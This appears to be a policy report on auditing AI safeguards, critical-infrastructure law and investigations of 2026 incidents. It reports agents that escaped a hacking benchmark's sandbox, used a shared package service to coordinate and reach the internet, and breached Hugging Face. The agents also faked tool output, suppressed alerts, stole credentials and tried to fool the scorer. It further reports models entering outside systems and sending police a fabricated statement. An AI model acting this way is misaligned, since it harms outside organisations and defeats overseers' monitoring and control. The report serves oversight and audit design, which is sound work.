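This is close to the three-lines model that banks use. The third layer would establish whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the Accord's words as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An Illinois auditor would check whether the company kept its published promises and so could miss a monitor that the framework never mentioned, but an auditor under the Accord would have to examine that monitor.

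However, the Accord gives that auditor almost no support. The National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications, independence rules, test methods or reporting requirements, and that nobody has to publish the results. The Accord creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates for some of the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the White House's deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

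Oddly, the auditor may start a month before the company has standards to audit against. Starting early might help if the auditor criticises the draft standards, but an auditor that helps to write them will later be judging its own work. "Monitor model safety" is also vaguer than the Accord's own wording. A firm could "monitor model safety" by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, without looking at any alert records. OpenAI already describes its agreements with four outside assessors as supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro, though most of that work examines models.

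### The regimes compared

The table leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, which would not have required developers to commission audits.

| Regime | Who is covered | Must outsiders audit safeguards? | By whom, and how often | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No; Code signatories normally need outside evaluations of the model | Evaluators chosen by the developer, for each new model unless an exception applies; experts chosen by the Commission, when it sees a need | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
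| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Only what the developer's framework describes | Auditor chosen by the developer, yearly | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general, all with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | No | No audit | No audit report | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
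| New York RAISE Act | Much as in Illinois | No | No audit | No audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Only what the framework describes, subject to federal minimum requirements | Auditor chosen by the developer, yearly | The public, with redactions; federal officials; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
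| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | As above, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Yes, including whether mitigations are adequate | Licensed verifier chosen by the developer, continuously | Federal officials; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day | After licensing rules |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Yes, but voluntarily | External auditor or evaluator; no set interval | A board committee | None | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

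### Are safeguards critical infrastructure?

Governments give special legal treatment to systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power grids. The main critical-infrastructure rules in the EU, Britain and the United States don't name AI safeguards among these systems.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers companies in listed sectors, including energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. The list includes certificate authorities but not AI developers. A developer that sells access to hosted models may fall under the directive as a cloud provider. It would then have to secure the computer systems behind the service, which should include those that run its safeguards. But NIS2 does not require the developer to have a classifier that detects dangerous requests, and even a secure classifier can miss them.

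The AI Act classifies some AI as high-risk because it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network. This classification protects the network from faulty AI, but it doesn't cover safeguards that protect the public from a chatbot or a research agent. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend existing security rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would also let regulators designate companies as "critical suppliers" if their failure could disrupt essential services. An AI company might qualify if hospitals came to depend on its model, but the designation would be based on the harm from losing the model, not from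 losing the safeguards around it.

The United States has recognised 16 critical infrastructure sectors since 2013, including information technology. This status leads mostly to voluntary cooperation, such as sharing information about threats. Binding duties come from separate laws for particular sectors, such as the one behind the NERC security standards for the power grid. A 2013 presidential order also required officials to list individual assets where a cyber attack could be catastrophic, but it excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services.

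Without a new law, designation could therefore add much in Europe but little in America. Under NIS2, supervisors can inspect the most important companies on site, order security audits, and fine them up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for breaches. For AI safeguards, the most useful provision would be the power to order an audit without the company's agreement.

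Simply adding AI developers to these lists could do harm, because critical-infrastructure law mostly aims to keep services running. If a hospital depended on a model whose classifier had crashed, a continuity rule would push the developer to fail open, so the model would keep answering without the classifier. A useful designation would name the safeguards and their control plane as the protected function, so that the duty to keep running applied to them and not to the model.

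Designation can also reduce openness. A 2002 US law lets companies voluntarily give the government information about critical infrastructure that officials then can't release under freedom-of-information law. Authorities also generally can't use this information directly in civil lawsuits if it was submitted in good faith. These protections encourage companies to tell the government about their weaknesses, but they could keep an unfavorable safeguard audit from customers and from a state prosecutor.

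### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how far a state can enforce good safeguards without requiring audits. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on two general areas of law that long predate frontier AI, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning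 something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

Some of the allegations are about the safeguards themselves. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the complaint refers to OpenAI's own October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

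California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI allegedly reported more than 80 losses of control, and if the court counted each as a violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack instead would bring that to about $1.75 million. A court order would matter more than these penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

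An audit in the spring, before the attack, might have helped. By comparing the list of runs with the monitor's records, an auditor could have found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring every run in which models used tools. But in an Illinois-style audit, the auditor would have reported a violation only if OpenAI's framework had promised wider monitoring. The Accord's test would have been more useful because it would have required the auditor to ask whether the monitoring and detection were working.

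Audit standards would also make the case easier to judge. Without them, the court has to decide what monitoring a careful developer would have had in July 2026, probably after hearing from experts who disagree. If the state wins on its claim about misleading statements, companies will have to be more careful with public promises. A developer that falsely said it had met the Accord's milestones could face a similar claim, even though the Accord has no penalties of its own.

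The suit could also make companies less candid. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office about the more than 80 losses of control. Other developers may decide it is safer to record fewer incidents, and California doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether their records are complete.

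## Investigating failures and acting on the findings

The public record of the attack behind California's lawsuit is unusually full. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR released a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

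### Which layers failed

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests, as is usual in tests of hacking ability, and relied on other layers to contain the agents.

| Layer | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keep each agent's code away from the machine underneath | Two agents took control of the machine underneath on 9 July |
| Internal package service | Supply software so that agents need not contact the internet | Agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet |
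| Outbound network controls | Block unauthorised connections | Blocked one agent on 9 July, which then got out through the package service |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| On-call staff | Investigate alerts and stop dangerous runs | Let the run continue on 27 June |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Detect cheating and attempts to escape | OpenAI used it mainly on internal coding, not on research tests |

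The package service was a common cause of failure. Many agents shared it, and it could reach the internet when they couldn't. The sandbox could keep two agents' code apart, but it couldn't stop them from leaving notes for each other on the service.

The test's tasks added to the problem. OpenAI's version has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An auditor of a test environment should therefore check the tasks as well as the barriers, since an agent with no honest way to succeed has more reason to look for a dishonest one.

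### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signals and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

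The agents' activity overloaded the package service on 4 July. While restoring it, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the service, which went online early on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board at that point. Agents used the rebuilt service to reach an outside website 47 hours after it went online.

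Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a day later staff found stolen credentials that connected the agents to Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access, and 22 days after staff had decided not to stop the earlier run.

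Even then, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI's current pause rule, which allows about an hour in total, would have stopped the agents before they read the secrets if everyone had followed it.

By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version still running. A developer can't reliably stop a model without a complete list of where it is running, so an auditor should check the developer's list against computing records before a shutdown drill.

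OpenAI has tightened its sandboxes, extended its monitoring, removed the package service from this environment, and put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code. In August it was still developing tools to halt whole categories of tests, and rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who may approve a restart.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an alert alone wouldn't have been enough, because staff also received one on 27 June.

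### Six days on site

Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The team talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

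OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for repairs because, if METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't remove the agents' motive.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts also differ on the logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked some of their tools' output. The fakes were all small, obvious tests, and the two statements may refer to different records. OpenAI should still explain the difference, because a monitor that reads faked output could miss an attack.

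Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one write-up didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Worse, Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

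METR is probably right that people couldn't have done the work in the time available. Future investigators could reduce the risk by having a model from another developer read the same transcripts, and by reading a random sample themselves. METR checked its data in a similar way, by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

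The agreement imposed limits that more time wouldn't have removed. OpenAI chose a period ending on 13 July, which excluded the later attack on its own infrastructure. The parties agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour, leaving out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs. Staff decided to let the run continue on 27 June, within the agreed period, but the questions didn't cover that decision. No independent party has therefore publicly explained why staff made it, which is what a safeguard auditor would most want to know.

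OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to print 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR says that, apart from what it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

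### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to Anthropic, the two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek report on the company's stock-market filing, puts the incidents at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active operation.

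Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found another set of tests with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as severe.

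Preparing the records METR requested exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search before METR had read any transcripts. The terms of METR's inquiry also look better than those at OpenAI. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research was separate from this inquiry.

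The terms of external reviews still vary. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Yet METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published four days after that article, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they expect different terms in future.

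### Access by right

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, doesn't have to negotiate for access. By law, its staff can enter an accident site and examine records, and the board can issue subpoenas. It decides what to investigate and publishes its own conclusions.

The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation because their engineers know the aircraft best. They supply facts and can propose findings, but they don't write the report, and the board bars their lawyers and insurers. AI developers could contribute in the same way. OpenAI's researchers were essential to METR's work, and they could have helped just as much if the company had not controlled the dates and questions.

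The board looks for causes and leaves punishment to others. Nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the facts its investigators gather may reach a court. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. This separation makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. An engineer who helped decide on 27 June to let the run continue would probably speak more freely to such a board than to California's attorney general.

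The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot enforce its recommendations. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, but can reject them. The board had called for automatic controls to prevent train collisions since 1969, but Congress did not require them on major lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. A similar board for AI would therefore need a regulator, or at least an auditor, to follow up its findings.

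It would also need companies to report incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, but two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know anything had happened. The law would have to define in advance which events a developer must report, including near misses such as agents taking over an internal service.

### METR's proposal

In late July, METR proposed a process closer to an accident investigation than what OpenAI then agreed to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. Companies would log every incident in which agents clearly defy their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead in-depth investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them thoroughly. The investigators would establish what happened, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They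 would then look for the causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work.

Investigating a failure requires much more access. Investigators would run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower early investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner.

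The OpenAI investigation was one of these narrower ones. It did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from reproducing the model's behaviour. A developer should keep a sealed copy that investigators can run in isolation.

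METR's plan covers causes inside the model well, but it needs similar detail on the company, such as who saw each alert, what they knew and why they decided as they did. As The Decoder describes it, the plan also depends on developers agreeing to it, whereas an accident board can investigate without consent.

### From a finding to a repair

Someone must then make sure that the company acts on what investigators find. The first step is to grade each finding, because the grade determines how long the company has and what it must restrict in the meantime. One possible scale is:

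| Grade | Example | Restriction until repaired | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Agents control a safeguard or reach outside systems | Stop every run that relies on the failed safeguard | No restart before a successful retest |
| Serious | A monitor misses some runs | Stop those runs or move them under a working monitor | 7 days |
| Moderate | Staff often answer alerts late | Put more people on call | 30 days |
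| Minor | Approval records are incomplete | None | 90 days |

As with misses in an incident replay, a failure's severity grade should reflect what the failure made possible, and the team that owns the safeguard shouldn't set it. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese report. One model exploited a flaw in a university's website to run commands on its server. Another sent the police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder, which never reached the detectives because a filter marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minor. On the scale above, running commands on an outsider's server would be critical, even if the model only did harmless calculations there.

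Testers who didn't build the repair should then attack it, including by routes the original attackers never used. The risk function can close moderate or minor findings, but an outside auditor should close more serious ones. If a deadline passes, the affected work should stop automatically unless someone outside the team grants one written extension and tells the board committee.

OpenAI's first repair shows what can go wrong without these steps. On 5 July, staff knew that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service, which would be a critical finding. They blocked the known route and removed the shared login from new runs. OpenAI's timeline for 6 July records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Those failures could have looked reassuring, but the agents found another route almost immediately after the tests resumed the next day.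 A few days of determined attacks on the rebuilt service might have revealed that route before the agents found it.

Managers who know that an overdue finding will automatically suspend their training run will press for findings to be graded lower and closed quickly. This is the main reason to have other people grade and close findings. An auditor should also reopen a random sample of closed findings each year.

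### Who decided to stop and restart

In 2026, the developers made these decisions themselves. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, stopped ExploitGym on 19 and 20 July, and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It now returns models to use one workload at a time, under restrictions that it sets and checks.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic lifted its pause on outside cyber tests of unreleased models before it had finished investigating, though it also introduced new rules for testers and moved 150 product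 engineers to security work. Nine days after that announcement, it disclosed the fourth incident.

With its October disclosure, Anthropic cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. Setting a condition like this is better than setting a fixed number of weeks because the length of the cutoff then depends on the repair. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

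Besides these pauses, Newsbomb reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the model's weights. Developers should keep the decision to stop a run, because they can do it within minutes, while an outside body might need days to understand the problem. Restarting is less urgent, so after a critical finding a developer can wait until an outside tester has tried to break the repair.
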